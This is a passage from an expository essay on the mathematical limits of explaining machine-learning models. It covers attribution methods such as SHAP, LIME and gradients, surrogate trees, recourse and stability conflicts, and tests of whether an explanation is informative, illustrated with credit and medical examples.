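Random models are the worst case. For a random model of 20 yes/no features, Rao's proof shows that every explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits, or 27,000 characters, is almost certainly wrong about at least a quarter of the possible applicants. Rao's stated result, which covers explanations almost as long as the full table of decisions, is too strong. An explanation could list the correct decisions for 60 per cent of applicants and assign the rest whichever decision is more common among them. It would take little more than 60 per cent of the table's length and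 be wrong about at most 20 per cent of applicants.

Most trained models are smoother than a random table, in that similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. Suppose all d features lie between 0 and 1 and the output changes by at most L per unit of distance. One can divide the input space into small cells and state one output for each cell. To keep the error below δ, each side needs about L√d/(2δ) cells. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two features need 64 cells and ten features need about a trillion. This method works for every smooth model, but many have a much shorter description. Rao also claims a minimum error for explanations of any smooth model. This cannot be right, because a model that gives everyone the same score is smooth and can be explained exactly in one line. One can show by counting, however, that some smooth models need descriptions roughly as long as the list of cells.

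A local explanation has less to cover, so its error need not exceed that of a global one. Rao makes the stronger claim that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size, but the proof works only for neighbourhoods of radius up to δ/L. Within that distance the model's output changes by no more than the permitted error, so "everyone here scores about 0.4" is an accurate enough explanation, although an applicant couldn't learn from it how to raise the score.

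Rao infers that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, readable explanations, and negligible error all at once. This holds for models that have no short approximation. Whether a given credit model has one depends on that model and can't be determined from the general theorems.

### Explanations with a fixed form

In practice, explanation methods use a fixed form, usually a sum with one term for each feature, rather than searching through all short programs, and this form adds further limits. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) studies methods such as SHAP and LIME, which remove features from an input and record how the output changes. It gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1 unit to test A, 1 to test B and 2 to test C. The doctor asks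 what the system would recommend without test C and expects 2 units, but it recommends 3 and now attributes 1.5 to each remaining test.

Zhang and colleagues proved that such conflicts are unavoidable. They call an explanation method efficient if its formula reproduces the model's output for the explained input (local accuracy), and consistent if it uses the same formula for every combination of removed features. If a method were both, its formula would match the model everywhere, so the model itself would have the readable form. The bank's two-feature model cannot be written as a sum a + bA + cB, because the three refusals force a, b and c to be 0, and the formula then gives 0 for the applicant whom the bank approves. The theorem depends on what counts as readable. If readers can also understand a product of two features, A × B is a readable formula and the conflict disappears.

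Zhang and colleagues propose a weaker goal, truthfulness, which requires the formula to capture exactly the part of the model that the chosen form can express. For the bank, the truthful sum is A/2 + B/2 − 1/4. It gets the average effect of each feature right but omits their interaction, which leaves an error of 1/4 for every applicant.

Their own method fits formulas that include products of up to three features. On film reviews, with sentences as features, the part of the model that such formulas could express but the explanation missed was 0.17 for their method, 1.39 for SHAP and 5.34 for LIME. The comparison favours the richer formulas, since SHAP and LIME have no terms for products. The richer formulas are also longer. For an image that Zhang and colleagues divided into 16 regions, the formula can have 697 terms, although their method sets many of them to zero, while SHAP gives 16 numbers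 and a constant. Attribution scores also have limits that do not depend on length.

Simplifying a heat map can also make it less faithful. Many image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative signals and leave positive ones unchanged. The sharp bend at zero makes the network's slopes jump from pixel to pixel, so a map of plain gradients looks grainy. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, in effect explaining a smoother model than the one in use. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much fine detail a map contains and took the change from the plain gradient map, which they call the explanation gap, as a sign of lost faithfulness. They also trained networks with a rounded version of the ReLU unit.

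| Method | Detail, ReLU network | Gap | Detail, smoother network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| GradCAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |

(Mehrpanah and colleagues multiplied all values by 10,000.)

For the ReLU network, SmoothGrad removed about a quarter of the detail and produced the largest gap. The smoother network's maps were already simpler, so its plain gradients needed no smoothing. The gap is a rough measure, since two equally detailed maps can highlight different objects, and the plain gradient's gap is zero by definition. But the comparison illustrates that changing the model can make a faithful explanation of it simpler, which the theorems don't rule out.

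### When a simple approximation exists

A developer who wants a simple stand-in for a complex model would like to know in advance whether there is one. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied this for decision trees. They fix a family of simple yes/no questions, build trees from those questions, and measure a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of questions it asks about any input. Provided the family is not too rich (technically, its VC dimension must be finite), they proved that every classifier falls into one of three cases:

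- For some populations of inputs, no tree gets close to the classifier.
- Trees can get as close as one likes for every population, but no formula limits their depth in terms of the accuracy wanted.
- A single maximum depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

One example is a classifier that answers yes for points inside a disk. If a decision tree's questions concern only a point's horizontal position, it cannot separate two points on the same vertical line, one inside the disk and one outside. If the questions can use any straight line, the tree can trace a polygon around the disk, but the polygon needs more and more sides as the data get closer to the disk's edge. If no data lie in a thin ring around the edge, a polygon whose sides lie within that ring classifies every point correctly.

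There is no intermediate case in which the necessary depth grows slowly with accuracy. If trees of some fixed depth do slightly better than guessing on every population, a majority vote can combine them into a deeper tree, still of fixed depth, with any desired accuracy. This technique comes from boosting, which builds a strong classifier out of weak ones.

The fixed depth can be too large to be useful, though. A tree that tests all 20 of the bank's features, with depth 20 and about a million leaves, reproduces any model of those features exactly. Every such model therefore belongs to the third case, including the random ones that need 150,000 characters. If trees of depth 3 are right at least 60 per cent of the time on every population, a related bound from Bressan and colleagues guarantees 99 per cent accuracy only at a depth of several hundred. The theorem also allows a different tree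 for each population, so a surrogate that works for this year's applicants may fail for next year's.

### Using a readable model instead

Because simplification loses information, Rudin argues that people who face high-stakes decisions should not have to rely on explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box completely would be the same function and could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. Rudin therefore wants developers to build models that people can read from the start, and thinks explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice.

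Rudin argues that readable models often predict with negligibly different accuracy from black boxes on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes, once the developers have prepared the data carefully. There are usually many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection of them is likely to include a simple one. The three-rule alternative to COMPAS is an example. Finding such a model can take more computation and expert work than training a black box.

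Later evidence for tabular data supports Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model, which sum a separate curve for each feature, with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. It found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But an additive model with dozens of curves is still much harder to understand than three rules.

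For long outputs, however, the inequality of Suzuki and Wang implies that a short model can predict much worse than a large one. In the earlier example, the answer took 10,000 bits to specify and the large model's log-loss was 1,000 bits. A readable model 2,000 bits long would have a log-loss of almost 8,000 bits, again leaving the constant aside. The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. No theorem prevents a short rule from predicting arrests or loan defaults as well as a large network does, since much of what decides these outcomes is not in the data. A program that answers questions on any subject has to store more knowledge than a few rules can hold. Rudin's advice is therefore strongest for the courts and lenders it was meant for, and offers little to someone overseeing a language model.

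### Explanations as idealisations

Some philosophers of science argue that an explanation can be wrong in places and still be fit for use. For example, physicists treat the molecules of a gas as points that do not attract one another. This is false, but it yields a simple law that predicts pressure well and shows that the size of the molecules makes little difference under ordinary conditions. Will Fleisher, in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), argues that post-hoc explanations can help people understand a model in the same way, because they deliberately leave out minor influences to draw attention to the major ones. A completely faithful explanation, such as a list of all the weights, would be worse for this purpose.

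The comparison with the ideal gas law also sets a standard that many explanations do not meet. Physicists know roughly at what pressures and temperatures the law fails, but someone who receives a list of feature scores usually does not know when the scores are unreliable. In *SIDEs* (2024), Emily Sullivan accepts that a good explanation can contain falsehoods, and asks whether its particular distortions serve its purpose. Sullivan concludes that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations currently fail this test, though they could improve.

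The disagreement with Rudin is then about who uses the explanation and for what. "Approve if income is high" might be an acceptable idealisation for a manager forecasting next month's loans, if few high earners live in unfavoured postcodes. It is no use to a high earner refused because of their postcode, since it leaves out cases like theirs. An anchor avoids this problem by specifying which cases it covers, so an applicant can tell at once whether it applies to them.

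## What can attribution scores tell a reader about the model's behaviour?

Unlike an anchor, a list of attribution scores leaves readers to decide what follows from it. Many take a score's sign to show which way the prediction would move if the feature increased. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses SHAP to explain predicted risks during operations, interprets a positive score to mean that the feature generally raises the predicted risk. An applicant who reads the attributions for a credit score this way might try to increase every feature with a positive number and reduce every feature with a negative one, but for some models these changes would lower the credit score.

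### A negative score on a rising curve

Suppose a model has one feature x and the output f(x) = x² − x, and the reference data are spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. With only one feature, its SHAP score is the model's output minus the average output over the reference data. The average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 0.75, so the average output is 0.75. At x = 1 the output is 0, so the score is −0.75. But the slope of f at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = 1, so a small increase in x raises the output. The score correctly indicates that the output is below average, but it does not show what happens if x changes.

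Let f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the score is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens with probability 0.31. The score therefore gives the correct sign of the slope 69 per cent of the time, but always guessing that the slope is negative would be right just as often.

The size of the score is much more useful here. A reader who knows that the model has the form ax² − x can calculate the exact slope as 8 times the score plus 7. How much a reader can learn from a score therefore depends on which models they consider possible.

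### Scores as evidence for a hypothesis

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, asked whether any rule for reading scores would work when the reader considers a wide range of models possible. They treated the reader as someone testing a hypothesis about the model's behaviour near the input x, for example that raising income slightly would raise the output. The reader sees the scores and gives a verdict, possibly with some randomness. Two numbers describe the quality of the rule:

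- Sensitivity is the probability of the verdict "rises" when the output does rise, for whichever such model makes this probability smallest.
- Specificity is the probability of the verdict "does not rise" when the output does not rise, again for the worst such model.

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that readers of the scores cannot do better in the worst case:

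specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness here means that the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. If a function h depends on feature j alone, both methods give feature j the score h(xⱼ) minus the average of h, and every other feature 0.

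The proof assumes that, for each feature, some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the hypothesis concerns. It also assumes that the model class is rich enough to include models that behave one way near x and another way farther away, as neural networks can.

Take two functions of one feature, f(x) = x² − x and g(x) = 0.75 − 0.75x, with the same reference data as before. Both output 0 at x = 1 and average 0.75 over the reference data, so the feature gets a score of −0.75 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is +1 and the slope of g is −0.75, so any conclusion about the sign of the slope drawn from the score alone will be wrong for one of them.

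With more features, the construction is as follows:

1. Take a model f whose output rises near x and a model g whose output does not. Let cⱼ be the score of feature j for f minus its score for g.
2. For each feature j, choose a function hⱼ that is 0 when the feature is close to xⱼ and whose average over the reference data is cⱼ.
3. Add all these functions to f. Nothing changes near x, so the output still rises there. But the score of each feature j falls by cⱼ and now equals its score for g.

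The reader sees the same scores for the altered f as for g, and so answers "rises" with the same probability p for both. Sensitivity is therefore at most p and specificity at most 1 − p.

The theorem limits the use of complete and linear attribution scores to infer how the model responds to changes near x. Its construction does not work if the reference data all lie close to x. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, wrongly summarise the theorem as showing that completeness and linearity are incompatible, since SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar mistake when it presents the theorem as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

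### Trained networks

The worst case may be rare, because developers do not choose their models to mislead readers. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. The tester used a feature's score to judge which way to change the feature to improve the output (the recourse task) and whether the output depended on the feature at all (the spurious-feature task). Judgements based on SHAP and integrated gradients were often little better than guessing.

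Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did better in some of the comparisons. Both depend mainly on the model's behaviour near x. A gradient is exact for tiny changes but can mislead about larger ones. For f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, the gradient is positive, which suggests that lowering x would lower the output, but lowering x to −0.5 raises the output from 0 to 0.75.

The recourse results are partly due to the test using only the sign of each score, which can mislead even when the model is a straight line. Suppose f(x) = 2x and the average of x in the reference data is 0.5. At x = 0.2 the score is 2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.6, which is negative because x is below average, even though raising x raises the output. A reader who knows the average can recover the slope of 2 by dividing the score by x minus the average. The poor results for SHAP and integrated gradients therefore do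 not show that their scores lack information about these networks.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved a related result for models that are nearly linear. It applies to methods that are complete and linear and give 0 to features the model ignores. For a single baseline x′, the score of each feature is

φⱼ = (slope of f in feature j at x) × (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) + remainder

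When all features lie between 0 and 1, the vector of remainders has length at most Lₓ × d × M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the model, and Lₓ limits how far the scores can move when the model's outputs change by a given amount. A linear model has no curvature, so its remainders are zero.

For one feature, calculus gives a more precise limit. The score divided by x − x′ is the average slope between the baseline and the input, and it differs from the slope at x by at most M × |x − x′|/2. If the average slope is 0.5, |x − x′| is 1 and M is 0.4, the slope at x lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reader can be sure it is positive.

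The limit is harder to use in practice because it grows with the number of features and depends on M, which a reader cannot work out from the scores. It also fails at the sharp bends of ReLU networks, where the curvature is infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau handle this by smoothing the network slightly, but M grows as the smoothed version gets closer to the original. A worst-case theorem cannot establish how often scores mislead readers about trained networks, and nobody has a general figure for this.

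Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive and prefer to keep only linearity. One of the scores they derive is the model's average output when one feature keeps its value and the others vary over their whole range. The construction of Bilodeau and colleagues still applies to this score if there are at least two features, because each feature's score averages over inputs far from x. One can therefore add functions hⱼ to the model that set the scores to any chosen values without changing the model near x.

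### Zero scores and unused features

A score of 0 may seem to show that the model ignores the feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) gives a counterexample with two features spread evenly between −1 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂)

The SHAP score of x₁ is cos(2πx₁). At x₁ = 1/4 the score is 0, although the output changes faster with x₁ there than almost anywhere else. A reader needs scores for many inputs to draw a conclusion about the whole model.

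Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over their dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, proved that even this can fail. For a small example, suppose half of the bank's past applicants have both a high income and a favoured postcode, and the other half have neither. The bank uses the following model, and we compute SHAP with these past applicants as reference data, varying the missing features without regard to their correlation:

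| Income | Postcode | Among past applicants? | Model's output | SHAP score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | not favoured | yes | 0 | 0 |
| high | favoured | yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| low | favoured | no | 1 | +0.25 |
| high | not favoured | no | 0.5 | +0.25 |

Income gets a score of 0 for everyone in the data. Yet if an applicant from the first row had a high income and the same postcode, the output would rise from 0 to 0.5. The score is 0 because fixing the low income before the postcode raises the average output by 0.25, fixing it after the postcode lowers the output by 0.25, and the two effects cancel. *Null importance* (2026) discusses such cancellations and explains that a score of 0 does not prove that the model ignores a feature, even though any feature the model ignores is guaranteed a score of 0.

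Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores. The shuffled data include combinations such as a low income with a favoured postcode, for which income's score is no longer 0. They proved that a feature has a SHAP score of 0 for every such combination if and only if the model ignores it on all of them. If a feature's average score is small but not 0, removing the feature has only a small effect. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, the most common way of approximating SHAP values. These results are compatible with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns what a reader can infer from the scores at one input about the model's behaviour near that input. The drawback of shuffling is that a feature may get a high score only because of combinations that never occur.

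A reader can also wrongly take a non-zero score to mean that an input is, by itself, related to the outcome. Suppose a model predicts the weight of a lorry's cargo by subtracting the weight of the empty lorry from the weight of the loaded one. If heavy and light lorries carry similar cargoes, the empty weight by itself gives no information about the cargo. But the model needs it, so attribution methods give it a non-zero score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats such scores as a fault and lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that produce them. The criticism is fair when scientists use scores to find measurements related to an outcome, but the score is correct as a description of the model, which does use the empty weight.

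### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model can test its response directly instead of inferring it from scores. To find out whether an extra £5,000 of income would secure the loan, they can change the income and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question like this and evaluating the model as often as the question requires.

If several features can change at once, the tester can draw random inputs from the permitted range and keep the one with the highest output. Suppose there are p features, each of which can vary over a range of length δ. Suppose also that changing every feature by at most r changes the output by at most L × r. Any input whose features are all within ε/L of the best input then has an output within ε of the best. If the best input lies well inside the permitted range, the chance that a single draw is this close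 is

q = (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ

Making ln(1/α)/q draws is enough to keep the chance of missing below α. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 evaluations are enough.

That count depends on where the best input lies. If it is at a corner of the permitted range, half of the nearby values of each feature are out of bounds, so q drops to (ε/(Lδ))ᵖ. Compared with a best input well inside the range, the number of evaluations doubles for each feature. The best input is often at a corner, because this happens whenever the output rises steadily with every feature. For L = 1, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, a 99 per cent chance of success with five features takes about 14,400 evaluations if the best input is well inside the range and about 460,000 if it is at a corner. With ten features, even the easier case takes about 45 million. Random search is therefore practical for a few features, but larger problems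 need a better search method or a narrower question.

### Advice that works and advice that is stable

Applicants usually cannot run the bank's model, so they depend on the explanation for advice. They might expect the advice to work, and to be almost identical for two people with almost identical data. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models no attribution method can guarantee both.

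They call a method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a good enough result whenever the person can reach one. If a person at x can move by at most δ, the scores must satisfy

φ(x) = α × (y − x), with α > 0

where y is some input within reach that gives the desired result. The size of the scores does not matter, only their direction. If no such y exists, the scores can be anything. A method is stable, or robust in their terms, if φ is continuous, so that the scores do not jump when x changes slightly.

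A model with one feature, x, shows the conflict. It accepts an applicant when |x| is at least 1, and applicants can change x by at most 1.

- If x is between 0 and 1, the applicant can reach 1 but not −1, so the score must be positive.
- If x is between −1 and 0, the applicant can reach −1 but not 1, so the score must be negative.
- If x is exactly 0, the applicant can reach either, so the score must not be 0.

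A continuous score that is negative to the left of 0 and positive to the right must be 0 at x = 0, where it gives no direction. Therefore, no continuous score can meet all three requirements.

The general theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, provided that success is possible and that some people do not already have what they want. For each such goal, some continuous model produces the conflict. With several features, the proof places a similar one-feature function along a line through the input space.

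SmoothGrad and integrated gradients give continuous scores in these one-feature examples, so they must sometimes fail to guide people. For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives the score 2x, which is 0 at x = 0 even though moving in either direction would raise the output. Integrated gradients can also point the wrong way. Suppose f(x) = exp(−x²), the baseline is 0, and a person at x = 2 wants a lower output and can move by at most 1. The score is negative, which points left, but moving left raises the output.

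Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem in a program that checks profile pictures. The program measures the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects pictures with too little contrast. If the two are equally bright, making the background lighter or darker would increase the contrast. For one such picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of 0. SHAP and two versions of LIME also produced flat maps, and following them would have changed the whole picture evenly without adding contrast.

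Counterfactual explanations have the opposite weakness. They always give advice that works if any is within reach, but that advice can change abruptly between similar applicants. In the example with |x|, an applicant at 0.01 is correctly advised to move up to 1, and one at −0.01 to move down to −1. When a method cannot provide both properties, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritise recourse. Forcing the scores to be smooth would hide the fact that the nearest way to acceptance changes abruptly at 0.

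### Ways round the conflict

One solution is to give people several options. An explanation that lists both 1 and −1 does not need to jump at 0, because it can offer both to everyone near the middle who can reach them. Another solution is to explain the decision in different terms. "Increase the contrast" is correct and stable advice for every rejected picture, while advice about single pixels has to be either to lighten or to darken them.

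The conflict also disappears for some models. Fokkema and colleagues proved that if the accepted inputs form a closed convex set, the nearest accepted input is always unique and changes continuously with x. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A bank that requires both a minimum income and minimum savings has a convex set of accepted applicants. If it instead accepts people who meet either requirement, the set is not convex, and two similar applicants may get different advice, one to earn more and the other to save more.

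Some newer methods use convexity. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for changes that would satisfy a whole group of models that predict almost equally well, so the advice is less likely to fail if the lender switches to another model in the group. When the models' scores are weighted sums of the features, the inputs that satisfy the whole group form a convex set, so the recommended inputs for two applicants are never farther apart than their original inputs.

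Whether the conflict arises also depends on how much people can change. If applicants in the example with |x| can change x by at most 0.9, those with x between −0.1 and 0.1 cannot reach acceptance. The conflict disappears only because these applicants have no way to succeed, which lets a continuous score change sign in that range and still guide everyone else.

It is not known how often the conflict affects people in practice. If a classifier's inputs can be changed without restriction, the set of inputs with more than one nearest accepted input has zero volume, so hardly anyone would be exactly at such a point. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that everyone close to one has a near neighbour who gets very different advice. The number affected depends on the model and on where its users' inputs lie, neither of which the theorem determines.

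It can also be unclear whether changing one feature will change others. Suppose a model uses savings, and an applicant can change only income. If higher income leads to higher savings, a raise might help. If savings affect income instead, a raise leaves savings unchanged. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) proves that when the data fit both directions equally well, there may be no action that works under both. Better attribution scores would not help, because they describe the model and not the applicant's finances.

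### Scores after retraining

Stability can also mean that the scores stay similar when the developer retrains the model. Caraker and colleagues proved that this is impossible for some rankings of features. Suppose two features are closely correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. One random seed may produce a model that relies more on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on the ratio. A single ranking cannot be faithful to both models. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

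Attribution scores also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models that made equivalent predictions. Their attributions often differed, especially between types of model, such as trees and linear models. A developer who chooses a type of model for its accuracy therefore also affects which features appear important in the explanations.

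Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. This suits a scientist who wants conclusions that do not depend on a random seed. It suits an applicant refused by a bank less well, because only one of those models made the decision and the average may not match its scores. A ranking that changes with the seed can still be faithful to that model, though the applicant can fairly object that the bank's reasons would have been different with another seed.

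## When does an explanation teach the reader anything about the model?

What a reader can learn from attribution scores depends on which models they consider possible, as a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues illustrates. Günther and colleagues built a general test around this dependence. For any kind of explanation, the test checks whether it narrows down the possible models more than the output alone does.

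### Narrowing down the possible models

The test starts with the model class F, the set of models that the reader considers possible beforehand. The reader then narrows it in two steps:

1. On learning the output for an input x₀, the reader discards every model in F that gives x₀ a different output. Call the remaining set F_predict.
2. On receiving the explanation, the reader also discards every model that would not have led to this explanation. Call what remains F_explain.

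An explanation is non-trivial if step 2 discards at least one model. It is informative if F_explain is also less complex than F_predict.

The bank's two yes/no features give four kinds of applicant, so there are 16 possible yes/no models. Eight of them refuse the applicant with a high income and an unfavoured postcode. If the bank adds that a favoured postcode would have led to approval, four of those eight remain.

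An explanation that only repeats the output discards nothing in step 2, yet it can get a perfect faithfulness score. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines faithfulness through two properties, consistency and sufficiency. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes measuring sufficiency by finding the other inputs with the same explanation and computing the share that also get the same output. If the explanation is "the output is a refusal", that share is 100 per cent. A reason that the bank makes up without consulting the model is also trivial, because the bank could have given it for any model.

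An explanation can rule out a few models and still not be useful. Suppose the reader knows that the model is a decision tree that makes at most three comparisons, each between a continuous feature such as income and a threshold. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. A gradient of 0 for this applicant therefore rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at one of the applicant's values. For each tree ruled out, a nearly identical tree with a slightly different threshold remains possible.

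To disregard such tiny reductions, Günther and colleagues compare the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can match random labels. Draw n inputs from the population, toss a coin to give each the label +1 or −1, and pick the model whose outputs match the labels best:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ, and E averages over the inputs and the coin tosses. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has complexity 1. A set with a single model has complexity 0, because on average the model's outputs agree with the random labels as much as they disagree.

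For the bank, let approval be +1 and refusal −1, and suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common. With n = 1, the complexity is the probability that the reader cannot yet determine the decision on a random applicant. This probability is 3/4 when the reader knows only about the refusal and falls to 1/2 after the counterfactual, so the counterfactual is informative.

### Straight lines and small wiggles

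How much a gradient reveals depends heavily on the model class. Suppose a score depends only on income x, in thousands of pounds, and the reader knows its graph is a straight line. If the score is 0.4 at x = 40 and the slope is 0.01, the model must be f(x) = 0.01x. F_explain contains only this model and so has complexity 0.

Now suppose the reader knows only that the score stays within 0.001 of some straight line. One possibility is

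f(x) = 0.01x + 0.001 × sin(k(x − 40))

which also gives 0.4 at x = 40. Its slope there is 0.01 + 0.001k, which is 1.01 for k = 1,000 and −0.99 for k = −1,000. Yet both versions rise from 0.4 to about 0.6 between incomes of 40 and 60. The slope at a single point says almost nothing about this trend, and Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are uninformative for such classes. A second output would help much more. Scores of 0.4 at 40 and 0.6 at 60 fix the slope of the underlying line to within 0.0001.

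### Results for the common methods

Günther and colleagues proved similar results for four kinds of explanation. Most of the results assume that features vary continuously, so that any single input has probability zero.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader considers possible | Informative if the reader considers possible only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, or all polynomials | functions whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate, or polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
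| SHAP | trees of any depth, or sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | trees of any depth |
| Some input with the other decision | trees of any depth, or all continuous functions | trees of limited depth, or functions of limited slope |
| Nearest input with the other decision | – | trees of any depth, or continuous functions |

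The proofs of the negative results construct models that match any random labels without changing the explanation. For gradients, the construction starts with any differentiable model that has the right output at x₀ and replaces it with the bank's model inside a tiny ball around x₀, joining the two smoothly. The altered model has the bank's gradient at x₀. Its outputs on the sampled inputs don't change, because the ball can be made small enough to contain none of them.

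A limit on the slope alone does not prevent this, since the slope could change abruptly right next to x₀. But if the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, then for one feature

|f(x) − f(x₀) − slope × (x − x₀)| ≤ β(x − x₀)²/2

If the score is 0.4 and its slope is 0.01 at an income of 40, and β = 0.001, then the score at an income of 50 must lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

SHAP averages outputs over the whole population, but its scores at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. With continuous features, a randomly drawn person shares no exact value with x₀. One can therefore build a deep tree that puts a tiny box around each sampled person, gives each box any output, and adjusts the outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same, without changing the SHAP scores at x₀. This even works for sums of one-feature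 trees, where each feature's SHAP score is exactly its contribution relative to its average.

A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, each a box in which the tree's output is constant. If matching the sampled labels uses every leaf, none is left to correct the average. The scores then limit which labels the tree can match, so they are informative about the tree.

An anchor with precision 1 determines the model's decision for everyone who satisfies the rule, so it is informative however deep the tree is. If the precision is 99 per cent, a deep tree's exceptions can lie exactly where the sampled people are, so the anchor doesn't restrict their labels.

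Practical search algorithms for counterfactuals return a nearby input that gets the other decision, but not necessarily the nearest one. From such an input, the reader learns the decision at only one point. The nearest counterfactual would tell the reader more, because it implies that the bank refuses everyone closer to the applicant. The reader also learns more if there is a known limit on how fast the score changes and the bank discloses the counterfactual's score. If that score is 0.2 above the approval threshold and changes by at most 0.01 per £1,000 of income, every income within £20,000 of the suggested one also leads to approval.

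The theorems concern the class of functions the reader considers possible. The explained function doesn't have to be simple, although the paper's title suggests it does. The gradient of a straight line is uninformative to a reader who considers all differentiable functions possible, and a perfect anchor can be informative about a very complicated tree.

### Explanations that cover a region

Günther and colleagues propose two remedies. The provider can disclose properties of the model, such as the depth of a tree or a limit on how fast the slope changes, so that the reader starts with a smaller class of functions. Alternatively, the provider can certify the explanation for a whole region. For a gradient, the provider gives a radius r and a number δ, and guarantees that within distance r of x₀ the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. With this guarantee, the gradient is informative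 for the class of all differentiable functions of limited slope. The gradient alone is not informative for that class.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops the second remedy. In its example, a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank learns from a counterfactual explanation that having $14,000 would secure a loan. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. This plan assumes that the advice still holds for someone two years older and that saving more than $14,000 does no harm, but neither assumption follows from the explanation.

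An explanation card adds this information. In an example with German credit data, a decision tree rejects an applicant without savings, and the card recommends saving 100 Deutschmarks. The card also states that larger savings work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant could lead to a second rejection. The provider can read these limits off the leaf of the tree that contains the counterfactual. Another card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and a 32-hour week, but guarantees the better prediction only for people who do not go beyond a master's.

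A counterfactual with such a region is informative for all continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1. Knowing only that one feature can keep rising is not enough to make a counterfactual informative, because it covers only a single line of inputs, which has probability zero.

Their card for SHAP is meant for a doctor. It plots SHAP scores for age against age for the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. The provider also varies each patient's age in the model and draws lines showing the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. In one heart-disease example, the SHAP scores rose with age, although raising the patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk. The doctor can see from the wide gap between the lines that the plot should not be read as the effect of age. But the provider computes the lines from only 50 patients, so unlike a tree's leaf, they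 give no guarantee about other patients in the region.

One can also build regions into the attribution method. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) argue that Shapley values and LIME cannot reliably detect locally important features, even when the calculations are exact and the features are independent. Their method, R-LOCO, divides the inputs into regions where similar features matter, applies a global attribution method within each region, and derives a person's scores from that person's region.

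### Is the test too strict?

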